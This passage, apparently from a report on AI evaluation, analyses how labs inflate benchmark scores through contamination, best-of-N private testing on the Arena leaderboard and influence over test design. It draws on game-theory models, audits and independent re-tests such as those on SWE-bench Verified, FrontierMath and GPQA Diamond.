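But first place may also be worth less than it was. Raman and colleagues studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The effective number of developers that customers used, a measure that gives small developers little weight, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. If many customers are content with the fourth-best model, labs have less reason to compete for first place. The data do not show which effect is stronger.

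### Training every model before the test

Chen and colleagues' remedy is tune-before-test, which Zhang, Hardt and a colleague had proposed in 2025 as a way to make rankings more consistent. The evaluator gives every model the same amount of training on the benchmark's kind of task before testing it. A lab's own preparation then matters less, because every model already has the easy gains and further gains are expensive. Suppose that in the two-lab example the shared training preserved A's lead but raised B's cost of overtaking from $2 million to $12 million. B would no longer try to overtake, A would not need to defend its lead, and the ranking would be correct.

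Chen and colleagues tried this with five versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They used each version's size as a stand-in for its capability, trained all five for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each, and fitted curves to the results. Without shared training, a developer could change the ranking with 18 extra steps, but after 3,000 shared steps it would need at least 384,668 more.

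The second number, 384,668 steps, is extrapolated from curves fitted to data covering less than a hundredth of that range. Much less shared training might be enough. In a rougher calculation that ignores a constant factor, Chen and colleagues assumed that a higher place was worth 1,000 training steps to a developer and found that about four shared steps would deter overtaking.

Chen and colleagues also trained the five models on eight other benchmarks, where their assumptions held with a few exceptions. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the right continuation of a text, smaller models could not catch up with larger ones however long they trained, so nobody had a reason to try. They argue that rival companies' models are much closer in capability than a set of Qwen models that differ greatly in size.

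To use tune-before-test, an evaluator needs suitable training data, computing power and a way to train each model. If a company keeps its model private, the evaluator also needs the company's cooperation. A lab whose model has memorised the test answers could keep that advantage even after the tuning. Chen and colleagues concede that the method mixes up what a model can already do with how well it learns during the evaluation. A customer who will use the model as sold may care only about what it can already do.

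### When competition also improves models

Labs in the game described by Chen and colleagues can only inflate their scores, since their models' capability is fixed. Real labs can also respond to a bad ranking by building a better model.

*On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which contestants can make two kinds of effort. Creative effort, such as developing a new method, improves a model in ways that carry over to other problems. Mechanistic effort, such as trying hundreds of standard settings, only makes the model fit the contest better. Mechanistic effort works equally well for everyone, while creative effort works better for more able contestants. Each contestant's ability is known only to that contestant, and the final scores depend partly on luck.

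This contest has a pure equilibrium, partly because luck and uncertainty about rivals mean that a little more effort makes winning slightly more likely instead of certain. Enough noise in test scores might also give the two-lab contest a pure equilibrium, but Chen and colleagues left noisy tests for future work.

Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant's choices with what the same person would do working alone, without prizes. They define benchmark hacking as putting in more mechanistic effort because of the contest, but no more creative effort. The least able contestants do this. More able contestants put in more creative effort than they would alone, so they don't meet the definition, although some of them also put in more mechanistic effort.

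In this contest, larger differences between the prizes reduce hacking, whereas in the game by Chen and colleagues they can cause an arms race. This is because a bigger prize can reward real innovation in one game but only inflation in the other. ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, rewarded innovation in 2012, when an original neural network won by more than ten percentage points and helped to start the current era of AI. Critics of leaderboards should give them credit for this. But the organisers of AI leaderboards can't use prizes to reduce hacking, because customers and investors decide what each place is worth.

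Qiu and colleagues also report supporting evidence from 26 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They couldn't observe the two kinds of effort directly, so they inferred creative effort from scores that rose steadily and mechanistic effort from scores that fluctuated. This evidence is weak because patiently adjusting settings can also produce steady gains.

### Test questions in the training data

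Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a family of French-English language models, describes a game in which each developer chooses a level of contamination *c* between 0 and 1. Its payoff is

*m*(*c* − *c̄*) − *αc* − *βp*(*c*) − *γ*.

Here *c̄* is the average contamination among rivals, *m* is the value of an advantage over them, and *α* is the loss from making the model worse at other things. If someone detects the contamination, which happens with probability *p*(*c*), the developer loses *β*. A developer that contaminates at all also loses a fixed amount *γ*.

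If *m* is no greater than *α*, nobody contaminates. Otherwise, the only equilibrium can be one in which every developer contaminates at the same positive level, *c*. Suppose that *m* = 3, *α* = 1, the penalty *β* = 10, the fixed cost *γ* = 0.05, and the chance of detection is *c*². Every developer then does best at *c* = 0.1. Since they all choose the same level, nobody gains an edge, and each ends up 0.25 worse off than if nobody had contaminated. Tripling the penalty to 30 would stop contamination, because the gain would no longer cover the fixed cost.

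In the contamination game, a developer's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, and its reward rises smoothly with its lead. The game therefore has the stable equilibrium that critics describe, but a contest that rewards rank may not.

The Gaperon team had to decide whether to remove test questions from its training data, knowing that it would compare its models with closed models and with open ones whose developers had not removed such questions thoroughly. It left the questions in because it couldn't see that removing them was clearly in its interest. This is direct evidence of a motive that developers rarely state in public, though one team's account doesn't show how common the reasoning is.

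Contamination can also increase unintentionally, through the automatic filters developers use to select good training documents from the web. *Gaperon* reports an experiment in which four filters ranked about 100,000 documents, with 35 benchmark questions and their answers hidden among them. One filter, used for the open model OLMo 2, placed every hidden question from two popular benchmarks in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of documents would make such leaked questions about 20 times as common in the training data. The paper also estimates that 24% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, appear word for word in OLMo 2's training data, up from 1% for the first OLMo. Some of those matches are false alarms, such as generic questions that appear in many places.

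### Influence over what a benchmark measures

A lab can also gain by changing the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models firms that spend money to influence how much weight a benchmark gives each question. Suppose one lab's model scores 80 on programming and 50 on writing, and its rival's scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, the rival leads by 67.5 to 65. If the first lab persuades the evaluator to give programming 70% of the weight, it leads by 71 to 64.5.

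Esposito and Zhang state in Proposition 5 that firms have more reason to seek this influence when more depends on the scores and when the benchmark's designers are easier to sway. This follows almost directly from their assumptions and doesn't show how much influence labs actually have, but re-tests can't detect the problem it describes. Both models in the example score what the labs report, so measured inflation is zero, yet the ranking now favours the lab that influenced the test. Esposito and Zhang expect labs to influence benchmarks mostly through the choice of questions, and less through explicit weights.

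They also argue that independent organisations will produce too few good benchmarks, because the producer pays the costs while most of the benefits go to others. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) examine how to use existing questions. Most benchmarks average the scores on all their questions. Haupt and colleagues show that how well a benchmark serves the public depends on whether each question reflects something people value, how easily developers can improve on it, and how much its results vary.

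### Keeping the test secret

When an evaluator publishes its tests, labs know what to work on. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society if the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters. They propose choosing tasks at random and keeping them secret until the test. A lab that can't predict the test will prepare for everything it thinks might appear, possibly including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. If the lab's expectations match what people need, its best strategy for the test is also best for society.

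This advantage fades as the lab learns from each round. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks, and a model's scores on them typically differ from its average by 20 points. If the evaluator draws 100 tasks per round, chance shifts the overall score by only about 2 points, but Truong and colleagues' upper limit on the harm to society reaches half its maximum after ten rounds. If the evaluator draws ten tasks per round, the limit takes 100 rounds to reach that level, but chance shifts the score by about 6 points. Truong and colleagues find that an evaluator can avoid this trade-off in the long run by continually correcting and expanding its set of tasks.

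*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies secrecy in a simulated market with six labs, an evaluator, a media outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 consumer segments that differ in their needs and their trust in leaderboards. Each lab's model has six capabilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. In each of 40 monthly rounds, labs divide their budgets, the evaluator publishes scores, the media outlet reports, and consumers, the regulator and funders react. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the labs, regulator and funders, while in others every participant follows fixed rules.

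Thirteen benchmarks each weight the six capabilities differently. The labs can't see the exact weights, so they estimate them from their own scores and invest accordingly. On average, the benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than consumers do, which steers labs away from what consumers need.

Dave and colleagues compared each benchmark's published score with the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best matched it. They then replaced all the public tests with private holdouts, which are test questions the evaluator keeps secret so that labs can't train on them. In the runs with language models, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened in all 10 runs on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

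The clinical-reasoning test shows how secrecy can backfire. Its public version gives knowledge 65% of the weight, and its private version shifts the weights slightly toward reasoning. The labs' models are stronger at reasoning than at knowledge, because the benchmarks as a whole reward reasoning more. Suppose a model scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning, and the test measures only these two. Lowering the weight on knowledge from 65% to 50% raises its total from 57 to 60, although the model is no better at medicine and its users are no happier.

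The count of 10 out of 13 is weak evidence of how often secrecy would help in reality, because Dave and colleagues chose the benchmarks' weights, and which gaps widen depends on those choices. If the simulation starts with a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widen in the runs with fixed rules. If it counts only the consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switch between narrowing and widening.

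The usual argument for private holdouts is that labs cannot train on questions they have never seen. In their simulation, Dave and colleagues represent this, along with other differences between public and private tests, by changing the weights. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps came from scoring the same models differently, and very little from labs investing differently. The simulation does show that a secret test can measure something slightly different from the public one it replaces, which outsiders would have trouble noticing because they can't see the questions.

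Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses, not predictions about any real market. The simulation also leaves out most of what critics say about the press. Its media outlet never has to choose between an exciting headline and an accurate one. The outlet follows fixed rules even when language models play the labs, and it affects consumers only through their attention, with bad coverage making more of a lab's users look at alternatives.

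## Audits of the Arena leaderboard

The games and simulations described so far rest on assumptions about how labs prepare for a test. Researchers can check some of these assumptions against Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. Outsiders have collected records of which models it tested and how often, and one lab's entry led to a public dispute.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. Arena finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes and converts them to points on the Elo scale. If users prefer model A to model B in 60% of their votes, and B to C in 55%, then A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 35. A's 105-point lead over C implies that it would win about 65% of votes between them, even if users never compared the two directly.

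This shortcut lets Arena rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair. It works if the votes are a fair sample and users keep asking for the same kinds of things. Chance also affects the scores. For evenly matched models, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

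On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In the launch post, Meta reported a score of 1417 on Arena, enough for second place, but attributed it to an "experimental chat version" that was different from the one people could download.

Coverage of the release soon dropped the distinction. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* said in its headline that the new models beat GPT-4o and Grok 3 on the leaderboard, and its summary attributed the 1417 points to "the Llama 4 Maverick model" without qualification. Meta's sentence was literally accurate, but even the programmer and blogger Simon Willison misread it. His *Initial impressions of Llama 4* put Maverick in second place, and he then added a correction explaining that he had missed the phrase in Meta's announcement.

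Users who tried the downloadable model found it much weaker than its rank suggested. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) covered the story in several updates. When Arena switched on "style control", which adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. Arena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving this version, in which it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Arena said in a statement of 8 April, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. Arena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

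Maverick's low rank sounds worse than it was. The Decoder pointed out that many models had almost the same score, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maverick scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Artificial Analysis's index of seven standard tests.

Whether Meta broke a rule is also debatable. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, despite its title, that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But the entry carried no warning that the result did not apply to the free model. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) was harsher in its headline. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, blamed the model's uneven quality on services that had not yet set it up properly, and denied that Meta had trained it on test sets.

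Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a less favourable account to the *Financial Times* as he was leaving the company. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that "results were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had barely been involved with Meta's language models for years and was starting a rival venture, so his account should be treated with caution, but it fits Arena's published comparisons.

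LeCun added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. The models of reputation predict this kind of penalty when exposure is quick. Here exposure took only days, but the prospect of a penalty evidently did not deter the team.

### Testing in private

Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) audited Arena using about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the data came from Arena's own records. Those records left out models that developers were testing anonymously before release, so the auditors also collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025, asking each model who had made it. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so this did not affect the scores.

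Based on the models' answers about who made them, Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private versions to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks, and none from university labs. The method is approximate, since a model can be wrong about its maker. Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on one to four answers each. Without those seven, Meta would still have had 20 versions, twice as many as Google.

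Arena published a score only if the developer later released the model. A developer could therefore test many versions, release the one with the highest score and leave no public record of the others. This practice is known as best-of-N submission.

In its reply, Arena did not dispute the count. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been online since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It also said it had helped the AI company Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

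Willison noted that some of the auditors worked at Cohere's research arm, so they were criticising a leaderboard that ranked their employer's products. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never submitted private versions before the audit's experiments. Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this obvious to developers.

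### What the best of 27 is worth

If a lab submits identical copies of one model and each receives about 1,200 votes, chance typically shifts each copy's score by 10 points. The highest score will exceed the model's true score by about 15 points with 10 copies, and by about 20 with 27.

Labs usually test versions that differ in quality. Suppose that the versions' true scores typically differ from their average by 20 points, and that luck typically shifts each measured score by 10. The highest measured score among 27 versions will then be about 45 points above the average. Luck accounts for only a fifth of that gain, because it accounts for a fifth of the variance (10²/(10² + 20²)).

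| Versions tested | Gain if all are identical (luck only) | Gain if they differ | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 34 points | 7 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 45 points | 9 points |

If the lab releases the winner, 36 of the 45 points reflect voters' real preference for that version, and only the other 9, which came from luck, are inflation. Arena defends private testing on this ground, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

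The defence holds for users whose tastes resemble those of Arena's voters. It is weaker for anyone who reads the ranking as a comparison of labs, because a rival whose models are 20 points better on average, but who submits only one, would still expect to finish 25 points behind. Neither calculation applies to Maverick, because the version that earned the score was not the one users could download. Those users gained nothing from the other version's points, whether they came from luck or skill at pleasing voters.

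The audit's estimates of the gain are inconsistent. The main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives an increase of about 100 points in the expected best score from testing 10 versions, but an appendix, citing the same simulation, gives an increase of 50 points from testing 20. The first estimate requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires about 27. Neither estimate is a measurement, because the formula in the appendix accepts any standard deviation and the result depends on the one chosen. Arena correctly objected that the auditors had chosen the value arbitrarily.

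Arena estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The auditors' formula gives 18 for identical versions under the same conditions, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the effect, and an exact calculation gives 14. The two sides roughly agree on the effect of luck and disagree mainly about whether to count the gain from choosing a version that voters really prefer.

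Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena complained that the audit had left out the margins of error. It gave the scores of the identical copies as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 ± about 20. If these are the usual 95% intervals, chance alone would typically separate two identical copies by about 17 points, which is close to the gap observed. The result is therefore ordinary noise, as Arena said. The auditors' point was that a lab allowed to publish only the higher-scoring copy can use that noise to gain four places on the leaderboard. The 38-point gap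 between the larger models is harder to attribute to chance, because it is more than twice the typical chance difference if their margins were similar.

Arena also argued that points gained by luck vanish as new votes come in. This is true when the versions are identical. If Arena pools old and new votes, a lucky gain of 20 points after 1,200 votes shrinks to 10 after 1,200 new votes, and to 2 after 10,800 new votes. But news stories about a launch appear within hours, so most readers will see the score when it is most inflated.

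### Whose requests, and what they are worth

Every comparison also shows a developer what a real user asked for. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. In their sample, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while a model from the start-up Reka took part in at most 3.3%.

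Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users prefer good answers. It also rejected a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and put the share at 40.9%. The figures differ largely because they define "open" differently. The lower one left out models such as Llama and Gemma, which are free to download but have restrictive licences.

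Old requests help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the requests that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% came up again, word for word, in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

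The copy without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, the second copy won 42.7%, and the third won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, stayed between 64% and 67%. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%, the figure given in the audit's summary.

Arena replied that ArenaHard differs from Arena because its questions are fixed and no humans vote. This is a fair objection to the size of the reported rise. The same rise with human voters would be worth about 200 Arena points, but the experiment can't show that people would respond as GPT-4o did. The auditors note that rankings on ArenaHard correlate at 98.6% with those on Arena, but a correlation across ordinary models may weaken once developers train for the test.

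The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of overfitting (learning the test instead of the skill) than they seem, because practice at answering chat requests would hardly improve a model's scores on multiple-choice exams even if it made the model more useful in conversation. The experiment does show a large benefit from training on the test task, with three training runs and no fine adjustment.

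The auditors' last complaint was about old models. Arena listed 47 as retired, but 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons by the spring of 2025. Meanwhile, English fell from more than 80% of requests in April 2023 to barely half in January 2025. A model that drops out keeps the score it earned on the old mix of languages, so a strong multilingual model's score might stay too low. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models and removed one halfway through such a shift, the ranking changed. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

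### The rules in 2026

Arena has since adopted rules under which Meta's experimental Maverick could not have kept its place on the leaderboard. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on 30 April 2026, admits only models that the public can use. A developer may get a score on the leaderboard slightly before release if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released version will be identical. If the released version differs, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the public version.

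On best-of-N submission, Arena changed less. The main proposals in the audit fared as follows.

| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested versions | Only the developer sees results for unreleased versions, and may withdraw a version during the test |
| Set a strict limit on private versions | All developers may test several versions, as far as capacity allows |
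| Adopt clear rules for retiring models | A public list of retired models, with examples of reasons for retirement |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Roughly equal chances for public models, with more for new and leading ones |

To limit the effect of luck, Arena's policy is to mark an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted since its release. In April 2025, Arena planned to do this only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. The rule now covers every anonymously tested model but no longer specifies how many votes are needed. In the example with 27 identical copies, 2,000 new votes would reduce the 20 points gained by luck to about 7.

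Readers still cannot tell whether a score comes from the only variant a lab tested or from the best of 27, a case Milgrom did not explore.

### Arena's customers

Arena began in 2023 as a project of researchers at Berkeley and other universities, and investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026. Some companies that buy its evaluations also make models it ranks, so it has a conflict of interest like that of credit rating agencies.

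In April 2025, Singh and colleagues accused Arena of favouring a small group of large companies. Arena denied it the same month, saying that it treats all models according to its published policy. Both statements predate Arena's paid service, so they cannot show whether payment makes a difference now.

Customers cannot buy users' votes from Arena, but Arena decides how many private versions it has room to test and how often each model appears. It also shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests. Its April 2026 policy sets no separate rules for paying customers on these matters. Arena publishes its scoring software and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation. To check for favouritism, they would also need the records of private tests, which Singh and colleagues found missing from the data Arena released.

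Arena also has a strong commercial reason to be fair, since labs would pay little for evaluations from a firm nobody trusted. That reason weakens if the labs care more about a high rank than an accurate one.

### How many tests a developer must rig

Many other leaderboards combine scores on a fixed collection of tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) works out how many of those tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place. It treats the tests as voters in an election, and training on a test as bribing that voter to put the developer's model first.

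How much a single test can affect a model's rank depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines scores. Suppose it averages ten tests, and the leading model averages 80 while a challenger averages 74. The challenger is 60 points short in total, so if it scored 40 on one test, raising that score to 100 would close the gap.

This trick works less well under mean win rate, which takes the share of models that a model matches or beats on each test and averages it across tests. Winning a test by one point then counts as much as winning it by fifty. Gordienko and colleagues also examined the median score and pairwise majority, under which the winner must match or beat every rival on at least half the tests. They applied all four rules to published results for MMLU and for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

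| Rule | MMLU: subjects needed, out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks needed, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These numbers are for the median model, and models near the top need far less. Of the 22 models in the MMLU data, two besides the leader could take first place under the mean score by training on five subjects or fewer, while none could under mean win rate.

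Gordienko and colleagues assumed that training on a test produces a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tests. Real leaks of test questions raise scores less, so a real developer would probably need to rig more tests. Finding the smallest set of tests to rig under mean win rate is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty gives little protection in practice, since the researchers computed exact answers for both benchmarks.

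A drawback of mean win rate is that a model's score can change when other models join or leave the list. Partly for this reason, the organisers of HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, used mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

Arena's votes also don't record how much better the winning answer was. A lab therefore can't raise a model's rank much by making it excellent at a few kinds of request. The model has to win slightly more often on nearly all kinds. A change of style can produce those wins, because a model can add length, headings and emoticons to almost any answer.

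## Announced scores compared with independent re-tests

Most scores in launch posts come from tests with right and wrong answers, so an outsider can repeat the test, or build a similar one, and see whether the released model does as well as its developer announced. Arena votes record preferences, so there is no correct score to compare them with.

### What a re-test can miss

The simplest re-test runs the released model on the same questions in a standard setup. It exposes scores that came from unusual tools, extra attempts or a version that customers never received, such as the version of Llama 4 Maverick tested on Arena. It cannot expose contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will score just as well in the re-test. A standard setup can also keep a model from performing at its best, which makes an accurate announced score look inflated.

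Re-testing models on new questions of the same kind keeps memorised answers from raising their scores. For GSM1k (2024), which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) classes as strong evidence, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the scores of the leading models of the time barely dropped. The new problems must be as difficult as the old ones, because if they are hard enough to lower scores by five points, even a model that memorised nothing will look inflated by five points.

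Labs now test their own models on new questions. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra's training data might have included old software vulnerabilities, so it built a second version of a hacking benchmark using vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

Fresh questions don't reveal training on the test task, since a model trained on school arithmetic will also do well on new arithmetic questions. This misleads only readers who take the score as a sign of general ability, but many do. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, first released in 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt gave older and newer models the same practice before testing them. This is the idea behind tune-before-test. Much of the newer models' lead over older ones trained with similar compute then disappeared. Labs have long since replaced the models in both studies.

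To check whether labs prepare their models for the tests they advertise, a researcher can compare scores on those tests with scores on tests that labs don't advertise. But a lab may advertise programming tests because its model is better at programming, so higher scores on them don't prove that the lab prepared for them.

### Memory and bad tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, which must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 tasks from an older set. Labs soon routinely reported their scores on it in launch posts.

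OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) withdrew the company's support for the benchmark. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original human fixes exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the details of a task from little more than its number. These results show that all three had been exposed to some of the tasks. OpenAI gave examples rather than a count, so the paper doesn't show how many points memorization added to the models' scores.

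GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because the hidden tests demanded something the description left out. In its written reasoning for one task, the model mentioned the software version that introduced the missing detail. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which gives a rough estimate of how much memorization added to the score. The actual effect could be smaller, since a good programmer sometimes guesses the missing detail, or larger, since memorization may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

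*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. In one, models named the right file from memory up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for other code, which suggests that contamination doesn't explain the whole 76%. In the other, the task's text or comments contained the solution in about a third of successful fixes.

Other faults in the benchmark make models look worse than they are. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a model had trouble with, its audit was likely to catch tests that were too strict and to miss those that were too lenient.

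The flawed tasks also provide a check on high scores. OpenAI called these tasks, about 82 in all or 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A model with no inside knowledge should therefore have scored no more than about 84%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 97% by September 2026, which leaves only 15 failures. Unless someone had repaired the tests, that model passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. It had either memorized the answers or become very good at guessing what the tests required, neither of which is quite the ability customers expect.

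The Decoder noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark on which rivals did well, though OpenAI's evidence included its own model. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. Leading models at first scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) warns against attributing the whole drop to contamination, because the newer tasks are longer and harder. Within eight months, the best score on the public part had reached 80.3%. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted its recommendation.

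The testing firm vals.ai has archived SWE-bench Verified as too easy for current models. Anthropic was still publishing a score on it with each release in 2026, while other labs largely did not, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026).

### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap between an announcement and a re-test concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, according to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that every model on the market scored below 2%, while o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings" got over 25%. When Epoch tested the released o3, it scored about 10%. Epoch published the result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

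Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or different problems. OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the earlier set means 45 solved problems. If the later set included all 45 and o3 had failed every added problem, it would still have scored 15.5%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of puzzle benchmarks, also found that the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before release.

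Chen's phrase about aggressive settings was accurate, and OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score. Like Meta's sentence about Maverick, his statement was true but described a system that customers couldn't buy. The headline figure was about 15 points higher than the released model's score.

OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but 50, a set that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was only verbal, according to The Decoder. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a commenter told Epoch to get the promise in writing and offered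 to bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI staff denied using the problems to develop o3.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. This is a fair criticism of how Epoch and OpenAI handled the arrangement, and Epoch conceded much of it. But Epoch's low result is evidence against the worst suspicion, that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. If it had, the released model should have scored far higher than 10% on a set that probably consisted mostly of problems OpenAI already had. The evidence would be stronger if the released model had been the same as the announced one.

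Other models soon reached about the claimed score. By April 2025, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on a harder tier that Epoch added later.

### Eight labs on one science test

Epoch AI also looked at less famous cases. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the announced score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with the score from its own test.

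| Model | Announced score | Epoch's score | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. For any one model, however, a gap smaller than roughly four to six points would have been indistinguishable from chance.

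Mistral had not announced a score, so Epoch used an outside result that the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that labs announced, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average excess was 1.1 points. If Epoch's errors are independent, that average has a standard error of about 1 point. The labs may therefore have inflated these scores slightly or not at all, but they are unlikely to have inflated them by more than about 3 points on average.

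This comparison is the best direct evidence that labs don't routinely misreport their results. Even Maverick scored close to its announced result here. But the comparison covers only one benchmark, GPQA, and models released from 2023 to 2025. Developers also have access to GPQA's questions, and if the models learned some of them in training, both the announced and re-tested scores would be too high.

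### Tests that labs do not advertise

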